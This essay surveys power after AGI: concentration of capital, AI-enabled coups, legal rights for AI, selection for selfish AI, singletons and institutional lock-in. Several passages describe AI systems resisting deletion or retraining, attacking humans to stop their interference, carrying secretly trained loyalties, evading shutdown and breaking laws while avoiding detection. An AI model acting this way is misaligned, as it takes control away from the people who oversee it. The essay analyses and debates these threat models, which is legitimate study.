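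Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises a similar argument in which everyone has about equally good AI investment advisers, so all fortunes grow at the same rate and inequality stays at today's level. Trammell and Patel expect inequality to widen, because some people will save more and only the rich can invest in many private companies. If two families start with equal wealth and one earns 10% a year while the other earns 8%, the first is 2.5 times as rich as the second after 50 years and six times as rich after 100. Today the poorer family's children could catch up by working or starting a business, but AI would do both better. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, notes that the argument involves many separate questions, including how easily machines replace workers and how fast equipment wears out.

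If Trammell and Patel are right, some people would at least remain enormously rich. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren Millidge (2024) doubts that their wealth would keep them in charge. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowners held most of the capital and controlled politics, so they were ideally placed to finance and own the new factories. Yet within 100 to 200 years they played a minor role at most.

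Many British landowners kept their titles but lost their power. Cheap American grain cut their rents from the 1870s, and in 1911 the elected House of Commons took away the House of Lords' veto over most laws. The Duke of Westminster is still one of the richest people in Britain because his ancestors' fields became some of London's most expensive streets, but he has no more say than other voters in who governs the country.

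Millidge gives several reasons why this could happen again. The most valuable capital takes new forms, as when factories overtook farmland. Investors can't buy a share of everything, because the fastest-growing firms are often new and need little outside money. Newcomers therefore keep part of the gains, and the original owners' share shrinks with each round of growth. If newcomers took 1% of the total each round, the original owners would have 37% left after 100 rounds. Millidge thinks newcomers probably take more than half, which would leave the original owners with under 1% after seven rounds.

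But the newcomers he has in mind are AI agents that build up their own capital. If the law doesn't let AI own anything, every gain goes to some human, so humanity as a whole can't lose its wealth this way, though most families still could. His other main reason, that shareholders rarely control a company's managers in practice, applies even if AI owns nothing. Obedient AI managers might solve this problem for shareholders, or they might obey the founder who installed them.

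Millidge thinks people might live far better than they do now even as their share of the economy shrinks towards zero. He expects their political power to outlast their economic power.

### Could everyone own a share?

Governments could spread ownership of capital before it becomes too concentrated. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026), co-written by the head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, ranks the main proposals by how much control citizens would get over the capital as well as the income from it.

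| Proposal | What citizens get | How they could defend it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Cash from the government | Vote for politicians who tax and regulate firms |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Income from companies that the state owns on their behalf | Also press the state to use its votes as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own, perhaps with limits on selling them | Also vote as shareholders themselves |
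| Universal basic capital with "kill switches" | Machines or buildings that each owner can shut down | Also switch them off, much as workers strike |

The difference between taxing a company and owning shares in it matters most when the company moves abroad. A government may lose the tax revenue, but a shareholder still receives dividends. Trammell and Ho include kill switches because these would replace the ability to stop production, which workers lose when nobody needs their labour. They admit that the idea may sound cartoonish and that badly designed switches would carry immense risks. A hacker, or a few thousand angry owners, might be able to black out a city.

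They also suggest that simple payments might last, since nearly every developed country already supports large groups whose work employers don't value highly, especially the elderly. This is encouraging, but workers who pay for pensions expect to grow old themselves, whereas someone who owns a million robots doesn't expect to need a basic income.

Trammell and Patel favour a steep worldwide tax on capital, with especially high taxes on large inheritances. It would have to be worldwide because capital moves easily. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one country raises its tax. If she puts all her new investment in the other and returns are 5% a year, she will have twice as much there as in the first after about a decade. If robot factories return 100% a year, it takes less than a year. The low-tax country might soon outgrow all the others combined, and they could no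 longer afford to punish it.

Governments could tax land without driving it abroad, but natural resources account for only about 5% of the world's income. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) compare taxing autonomous AGI systems to harvesting. Taxing them too heavily now reduces later income, just as overfishing leaves fewer fish for next year, so the best tax rate depends on how much people care about later income. All these taxes depend on a government that still wants to collect money for its citizens.

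### Whose orders would AI follow?

Rulers' need for soldiers has sometimes protected citizens. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow and failed partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. A ruler who had an obedient robot army, and whose revenue came from AI firms, could cancel an election without worrying about mutinies or strikes.

Tom Davidson and two colleagues describe three ways for a small group to seize power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025):

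- A head of state replaces officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. He no longer needs to persuade thousands of people to break the law.
- Someone at an AI company secretly trains its models to serve him. The models then help to build their successors and pass on the same loyalty, and armies and ministries buy them without knowing.
- A few executives or officials keep the most capable AI to themselves. They use it to plan, hack and design weapons while everyone else relies on weaker systems.

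In all three cases the AI does what some human wants. Solving alignment could make such a coup easier, because a plotter could rely on the AI to obey. A successful coup would leave only a handful of humans in control.

The obvious safeguards are to train AI to refuse illegal orders, to let outsiders search models for hidden loyalties, and to give courts, legislatures and rival companies access to equally capable systems. An AI that refuses illegal orders must sometimes disobey the person in charge. Someone has to decide which orders are illegal, and a president in a constitutional dispute will say that his are lawful. A developer could have the AI stop and wait for a court to rule, but this would help only if the court were independent.

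Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive even if labour lost its value. They argue that power may come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them, and that AI might spread destructive abilities widely. They compare the problem to exercise. People who stopped doing physical work could stay fit by going to the gym instead of returning to that work. This is a good argument for deliberately creating new sources of power, such as kill switches. But if all citizens could make biological weapons, any government would have a convincing excuse to watch everyone, and AI would make that surveillance easier.

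Some of the people who might end up with this power say they don't want it. In August 2026, Sam Altman warned that a handful of companies or people could come to control AI. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears* (2026) quotes him as saying, "The right approach is for people to deeply control the future." He added that fear of losing control to AI could lead people to trade away too much liberty for safety. That danger is real, since a government that licenses AI could also monopolise it. But Altman's company, OpenAI, keeps its most powerful models closed, so it is part of the concentration he describes.

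### Should the law treat AI as a person?

A company can own property, sign contracts and sue without being human. Some lawmakers want to prevent AI from gaining the same rights. Between 2022 and 2024, Idaho, North Dakota and Utah enacted laws that deny legal personhood to AI, animals and natural features. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would explicitly bar AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors.

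Pope Leo XIV took the same side when he addressed AI scientists on 30 October 2026. According to InfoVaticana's *León XIV advierte sobre la inteligencia artificial* (2026), he warned against giving AI rights or legal personality and called machines instruments, not persons. He wants AI developers to be clearly responsible for what their systems do. This is a strong practical argument, because if an AI agent were a legal person with $1,000, its maker might blame it for $1 million of damage and leave the victims with almost nothing.

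Denying AI property rights would also prevent the loss of wealth to AI that Millidge fears. But Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that some rights for AI would make humans safer. They consider systems that are roughly as capable as people and partly misaligned, rather than assuming that AI is obedient. Their argument doesn't depend on whether AI is conscious.

Today an AI system is property, so its owner may delete or retrain it, and the police would help if it resisted. An AI able to plan would expect this. Each side can therefore attack the other or leave it alone. For humans, attacking means shutting the AI down or changing its goals. For the AI, it means permanently stopping humans from interfering. Salib and Goldstein give the outcomes illustrative values:

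| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

People and the AI each do better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Attacking yields 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if it stays peaceful. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given each of them 3,000. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects to be deleted.

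A law against deleting AI might solve this, but only with certain payoffs. An owner could still make an AI work all day for human purposes, but would have to treat it better. Suppose that under this law an obedient AI gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI would rather obey than fight, which would get it 1,000, and humans would rather exploit it than leave it alone, which would get them 3,000. But if attacking a peaceful opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans couldn't give the AI more than 1,000 and keep more than 3,000 themselves. The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise of better treatment, since every improvement would leave humans with less.

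Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the right to make contracts. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked, and a court would make either side pay damages for breaking the deal. If each side gains 3 from every trade, each has gained 5,001 after 1,667 trades, which is more than it could get from a successful surprise attack. The AI would also need the right to own what it earned and to sue anyone who damaged it, or people could take back what they had given it. A single contract not to fight wouldn't work, because after a takeover there would be no court to enforce it.

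Trade doesn't remove the temptation to attack first, since a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking first. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting AIs rights would signal peaceful intentions. They cite evidence from human conflicts, including an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But neither side in that experiment could copy itself or rapidly become more intelligent.

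Their model also leaves out the chance that trade will end. They say that a preference for earlier gains would generally just require more trades, but more trades wouldn't always be enough. If each trade had more than a 0.06% chance of being the last, the expected total from trading would never reach 5,000, however long both sides hoped to continue. The model also keeps the reward for attacking fixed, though trade would make both sides richer and leave more to seize. This doesn't refute the idea, because real trades might be worth far more than 3, but it shows that peace requires both sides to expect to keep trading for a long time.

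People would also need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think an AI that was short of chips might hire people indefinitely, even if it were better at every job, because people don't need chips to live. If it were short of energy, which people also need, it would do better to take the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They accept that their proposal wouldn't restrain an AI that could overpower humanity at little risk to itself.

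Even a lasting peace could leave people with little control. In another of their examples, a war between humans and the AI would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each could then expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer a peaceful deal that gave them more than that. But if the AI's chance of winning rose to 95%, it could expect 76% from fighting and humans only 4%. Both sides could still find a deal they preferred to war, but it would have to give the AI more than 76% of all resources.

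Salib and Goldstein would deny AI the right to improve itself, to copy itself without oversight, or to keep its capabilities private. They take no firm position on votes for AI, and note that foreign companies can enforce contracts without a vote. They also suggest that an AI should keep its rights only if it doesn't use its wealth to become more dangerous to humans.

Whether AI should be able to own property and enforce contracts depends mainly on how obedient it turns out to be. If it has no goals of its own, it doesn't need paying, and giving it property would only make it less clear who is responsible. If it is misaligned and roughly our equal, making promises it can enforce might be safer than threatening it, because it would have every reason to resist a threat. But lawmakers may not know which kind of AI they have until after they have decided.

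### What have governments promised?

Leo XIV told the same audience that people already know many of the ethical principles for AI. Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* (2026) reports that he said the most urgent challenge is finding international institutions to apply those principles. His address is not legally binding. The laws that require human oversight mostly cover individual decisions, while the newest international statements are broader but much weaker.

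| Measure | Status | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| European Union data protection law | In force since 2018 | Organisations generally can't leave decisions with serious legal or similar effects entirely to machines; where they can, people usually have a right to human review |
| California health insurance law | In force since 2025 | A doctor or other licensed professional, not AI, must decide whether to refuse care as medically unnecessary |
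| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Six countries and ten companies signed it on 9 November 2026 | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, with no deadlines or common limits on risk |
| Manchester Compact | Britain proposed it on 30 November 2026 | Nothing yet |

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, goes further than the EU's data protection law. It requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can understand, override and stop them. These requirements were due to take effect in August 2026, but in 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 or later. They do little good if the reviewer can't tell when the system is wrong, and physicians in the trials of AI advice often couldn't.

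France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call. The Next Web reported in November that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. A company that signed could still decide that outside testing of its next model wasn't appropriate.

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office has announced that Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an agreement covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before a dedicated British law on AI. If other countries agree, the negotiators will have to decide which humans they mean, because an AI army under a president's sole command would also be under human control.

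## Could human control last against competition?

An agreement that humans must always keep control of AI would have to survive competition from anyone who stayed outside it. Suppose that people own almost everything, their AI systems obey them and the courts work. A group that reinvests more of its income than everyone else will still increase its share of the world's wealth each year, without breaking a law or attacking anyone, until the others hold very little of it.

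### The arithmetic of unequal growth

Let *R* be the resources of autonomous AI systems, which keep and reinvest what they earn, divided by the resources of people. If the AI systems' resources grow at a steady rate *a* and people's at a rate *h*, then after *t* years

*R*(*t*) = *R*(0) × *e*<sup>(*a* − *h*)*t*</sup>

where *e* is about 2.72. Suppose people start with 99% of everything, and their resources grow at 2% a year while the AI systems' grow at 5%. The AI systems catch up when *e*<sup>0.03*t*</sup> reaches 99, which takes about 150 years. If they grow at 30% a year, it takes about 16. A better start would help people less than one might expect. If they began with 99.99%, the AI systems would have only a hundredth as much to start with, but would need just twice as long to catch up.

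People would get richer throughout. In the slower case, they would be 21 times as rich when the AI systems caught up, and about 460 times as rich another 150 years later, when they would own 1% of the total. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) distinguishes two ways a group can be outcompeted. It may lose what it has and die out, or it may keep what it has while its share of the total shrinks towards zero. Bostrom considers even the second a disaster, because the winners would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported better lives. A shrinking share would also threaten human control, since the owners of the other 99% could overpower people as soon as those owners stopped respecting property.

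### Why the fastest growers would win

The growth rates above are only assumptions. Bostrom's argument explains why some group would probably grow faster than people who live as they like. It has four premises:

1. Future minds differ in how much they spend on anything besides growth.
2. They can copy themselves, and the copies share their priorities.
3. Much of what makes life worth living costs resources and does not earn them back.
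4. Nobody limits the competition.

If all four hold, minds that care only about growth end up with nearly everything, even if they start out very rare. If one mind in a million grew at 40% a year and the rest at 30%, the faster-growing minds and their copies would own half of everything after about 140 years. Bostrom thinks we can safely assume that at least some people, once uploaded, would make many copies of themselves and give up leisure to get ahead.

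He illustrates the third premise with two imagined futures. In one, people who have copied their minds into computers begin to hire specialist programs to do their arithmetic, choose their words and run their personal lives. Anyone who still does these things for herself falls behind. Eventually there may be a rich and complicated economy with no conscious mind left to enjoy it. In the other future, the workers are conscious but do only dull, repetitive work, because minds that took time to dance or talk to friends were outcompeted.

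People today often have fewer children as they get richer, which seems to contradict this argument. Bostrom replies that human instincts haven't adapted to modern conditions. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, but hardly anyone does. Selection has had little time to change this because human generations are long, but it would act much faster on minds that could copy themselves in days.

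Art and play might survive as a way of showing off, as the peacock's tail has. Bostrom doubts that we can count on this. Many displays in nature attract mates, which copied minds wouldn't need. Copied minds could also prove their abilities with less effort by letting an auditor inspect them. And extravagant displays aren't always worth having. Chiefs of the Kwakiutl people in north-western America, for example, competed by publicly destroying their wealth.

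Bostrom wants to weaken the belief that evolution will keep producing good results because it produced us, but he doesn't predict either future. Even if life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, the survivors would look back on an unbroken record of success.

### Would AI systems evolve to be selfish?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) applies the argument to AI systems that companies build from scratch. He begins with the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread more than others. AI agents meet all three, because companies customise them differently, build new ones from old ones and copy the most successful.

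Hendrycks then argues that natural selection may come to dominate AI development, because competition between companies and between armies weakens their safety measures. He also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfishness, meaning behaviour that spreads an individual's own traits at others' expense, whether or not the individual intends to. Together, these claims imply that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

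In one of his examples, some companies tell their agents never to break the law, and others tell theirs not to get caught. The second kind can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that is profitable, so it will tend to earn more and rivals will copy it. Similarly, an agent that is hard to switch off will outlast one that is easy to switch off.

Natural selection has also produced animals that help each other. Hendrycks argues that the usual reasons for this wouldn't protect people:

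- Animals help those who may return the favour, but people would have little to offer a far more capable AI.
- Animals help relatives, but people are more closely related to cows than to AI systems.
- Groups whose members cooperate can beat groups whose members don't, but a group of AI systems would do better without people in it.
- AI systems might reason their way to kindness. This would require moral truths that reason can discover, that are good for humans and that AI systems choose to act on.

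Hendrycks's first claim is less secure than his second, because it depends on who does the selecting. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that the breeding of domestic animals does too. Breeders can plan ahead and choose docile animals. AI developers also plan ahead, making large, deliberate changes instead of waiting for small random ones. They also borrow features from rival systems, so AI systems don't descend in the separate lines that natural selection works on best. A fiercely competitive market could still favour obedient products if customers wanted them.

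This is a good answer to the claim that AI systems must become selfish, but it makes people's safety depend on what the breeders want, and people have also bred dogs to fight. Armies will choose AI that wins, and companies will choose AI that sells, even if it weakens its users' judgement. Habits can also spread among AI systems without any breeder, as cheating did in Vaid's experiments.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems which "go feral", reproducing without human supervision, could be a grave danger. In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned that AI systems may soon be able to do this. In *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which AI systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which the environment does the selecting. According to HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network, the three researchers want control over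 AI reproduction to be centralised and "absolute and complete". Stuff, a technology magazine, reports that they think breeder-like control would make a catastrophe less likely, though an AI might still escape.

Boudry answered them in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). He takes natural selection more seriously than the argument that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power, because selection has already produced selfish and aggressive creatures. The two sides disagree about how close the danger is, but agree that people are much safer while they control which AI systems get copied.

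### What augmented people would have to give up

Augmentation could make people's wealth grow faster, but they would still have to spend money on whatever parts of human life they kept. Suppose augmented people earn the same return *r* as the AI systems do, but spend a share *c* of their income on living. Their wealth then grows at *r*(1 − *c*), while the wealth of AI systems that spend nothing on themselves grows at *r*. If people again start with 99% of the wealth, the AI systems catch up after about 4.6 ÷ (*r* × *c*) years.

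| Share of income that people spend on living | Years until AI catches up at 5% returns | Years until AI catches up at 30% returns |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 180 | 31 |
| 10% | 920 | 150 |
| 1% | 9,200 | 1,500 |

These people last much longer than the ones who grew at 2%, but AI still ends up ahead in every row. An evening off also means giving up more growth in a faster economy, for example when returns are 30% instead of 5%.

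Every kind of augmentation leaves people with needs or wants that put them at a competitive disadvantage. A genetically enhanced child still takes twenty years to grow up, and someone with a brain implant still has to sleep. An emulated person wouldn't need food but might want music and friends, and employers could choose to copy someone who didn't. Augmented people could compete by giving up these needs and wants too, but they would then have little left worth defending.

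### Could people save enough to keep up?

The table assumes that people spend the same share of their income however rich they become. The result is very different if their needs are fixed, so that they begin by spending a tenth of their income and never increase the amount. As they get richer, this becomes a negligible fraction of their income, and their wealth grows almost as fast as that of the AI systems. Their share of the total falls only slightly, from 99% to about 98.9%, and then stays there. People who love music can invest nearly everything now and still have as much music as before. This supports Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, that people with good enough advisers could match a rival's growth.

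Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that private saving would be enough. Faster-growing minds might steal from people, or get governments to pass laws that favour such minds. People's values might change, or their descendants might not share them. Even if a million people want humane minds to exist in the distant future, each knows that her own savings will make almost no difference, so she spends the money on something else. A tax or a common fund could solve this last problem, but only if somebody could make everyone contribute.

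Early owners might also keep what they have because growth has limits. Bostrom points out that even if people spread in every direction at the speed of light, the resources within reach would grow much more slowly than an exponentially growing population. Once every star within reach had an owner, nobody could grow faster just by claiming more, and shares would change only through trade, theft or war. Early owners could then keep large holdings for a very long time, provided star systems were easier to defend than to attack.

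Nobody knows whether war in space would favour the defender. In his July 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith said he was surprised at how confidently people tell him it would. One commenter on the talk put the chance at about 80%.

### Carlsmith's locusts

Carlsmith assumes that biological people will eventually be unable to compete as workers. But what people value might still do well, just as a child who can't defend herself is safe if her parents hire a strong guard. He therefore asks whether good values would lose even if AI served them perfectly.

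Some competition, such as an arms race, is wasteful for everyone, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that the rivals could agree to stop it. He worries more about minds he calls locusts, which want only to grow and to consume resources as fast as possible. In a new galaxy, they might burn all of it to reach the next one 1% faster. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips would save the matter for paperclips and agree to a slower race, but locusts would gain nothing from such an agreement.

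Good people could have other disadvantages. They might refuse to lie or to use a strategy that caused great suffering, and they might stop to think while less careful competitors went ahead.

Carlsmith also argues that a world of locusts might be less bleak than it sounds. They would have to be extremely intelligent to build spaceships and keep solving new problems. If any mind that can model itself is conscious, they would be conscious, and some forms of cooperation might help them compete. He is less hopeful about beauty and about kindness to the weak. He also admits that the argument is a little unfair, because he can pick the most dangerous rival from all the values a mind could have, while real competition might never produce a locust.

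Preventing locusts could also be terrible, because a government would have to know what minds everyone was building and what they were sending into space, and stop the dangerous ones early. Carlsmith compares this to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that none of them could overthrow him. He still concludes that the best futures would probably require people to restrain competition a good deal, at least competition with locust-like values.

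That seems right, though judging by the arithmetic, light restraints on competition would probably be enough in most cases. If one group saves slightly more than another, its lead takes centuries to matter, so people have time to respond. Strict control would be necessary only for minds that grew very fast and would never agree to stop.

### A world with one final authority

If one country tried to restrain competition by taxing growth to pay for leisure, it would fall behind countries that didn't, just as a person who took evenings off would fall behind people who kept working. It might drop the tax as soon as it saw this coming. Bostrom therefore argues that only a singleton, a world order with a single independent decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution. A singleton would have no outside rivals to outgrow it while it protected things other than growth.

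A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or a stable alliance of leading powers. It could even be a moral code that everyone shared, if the code included ways of enforcing itself. Bostrom (2006), in *What is a singleton?*, adds that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. It might leave most of life alone. An agreement between the United States and China could become a singleton if it covered every country and none could leave.

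Such an authority wouldn't have to ban minds that cared only about growth, since many might do useful work. Bostrom suggests taxing them, subsidising minds that live well, and banning only the most dangerous kinds. In the first example, the authority could keep people's share at 99% by taxing away 60% of the AI systems' income, which would cut their growth from 5% to 2%. If they grew at 30% without the tax, it would have to be about 93%. A country that imposed such a high tax alone would lose its AI industry to its neighbours, so the tax would have to apply everywhere.

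People could impose such a tax most easily while they still owned nearly everything. If AI systems grew at 30% a year, people would own only half after about 16 years, less time than an enhanced child needs to grow up.

### Could an institution last for millions of years?

A singleton that collapsed after a century would only postpone the competition. Past governments that were meant to last have usually failed. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, fell after 12 years. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could keep an institution stable for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. They use "lock-in" to mean an event that leaves far fewer long-run futures likely.

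They describe how AGI could remove the usual causes of collapse:

- An institution could preserve its founders' aims exactly. Written laws leave out most of what their authors thought, but a computer could store a whole mind, which later officials could question about problems its founders never imagined.
- AI systems could carry out those aims in place of soldiers and officials, who sometimes rebel. If the AI systems' values seemed to be drifting, the institution could start up an unchanged copy of the original and ask for its judgement.
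- If the institution already had far more economic and military power than anyone else, it could watch everyone closely enough to stop them from building rival armies or escaping into space.

Copying errors would be easy to control. Suppose each copy of a rule has a 1% chance of becoming garbled in any year, and each year the institution corrects every copy to match the majority. With three copies, most would be garbled in the same year about once in 3,400 years. With seven, that would happen about once in 3 million years. This works only if the errors are independent, so the institution would have to keep the copies far apart.

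Finnveden and his co-authors are less sure that an AI's values would stay fixed as it learned. They know of no convincing reason why the values couldn't stay fixed, but can't rule out every cause of drift. They also assume that developers will have solved alignment. If developers keep building more capable AI without solving it, misaligned systems will probably end up in charge. A stronger alien civilisation might also disrupt an otherwise stable institution. Finnveden and his colleagues argue that lasting stability is feasible, but don't claim that it is likely. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, is more cautious still. In his Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”*, he names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

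If lock-in is possible, it could protect almost anything. The same methods could guarantee free elections or make everyone obey one family forever. A dictator's regime would no longer depend on finding a loyal successor. Well-meaning founders could do lasting harm too. If Aristotle's contemporaries had been able to lock in their values, people might still keep slaves. An institution determined to keep its values might even forbid philosophy, in case a good argument changed them.

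### An unfinished constitution

Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist all changes except those made through processes its founders endorsed, such as voting or moral reflection. It could also leave some questions open at first, making itself secure for a few decades, then for a few centuries, while people worked out what they wanted.

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks the whole transition to superintelligence should aim for something similar. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he defines viatopia as a halfway stage from which society is likely to reach a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. He thinks humanity could put itself in a good position without first agreeing on a destination, just as a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do can still get a good education.

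MacAskill contrasts viatopia with designing a perfect society, which people have repeatedly got wrong, and with solving urgent problems one at a time, which gives people no way to decide whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security. His provisional list of what any society would need includes wealth, scientific knowledge, very little risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. He would also keep many futures possible, and arrange public debate so that better arguments tend to win. One version of viatopia is the "long reflection", which he proposed with the philosopher Toby Ord. In it, people make themselves safe and then take time to work out what a good life is.

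This plan suits people who don't trust their own present values, but it would be hard to carry out because keeping most futures open requires ruling out a few. If one company could send self-copying probes to other stars during the debate, the debate might no longer matter. Somebody would need enough power to stop such a launch anywhere. People would also have to make sure that whoever held this power could use it to prevent a runaway expansion but not to end the debate.
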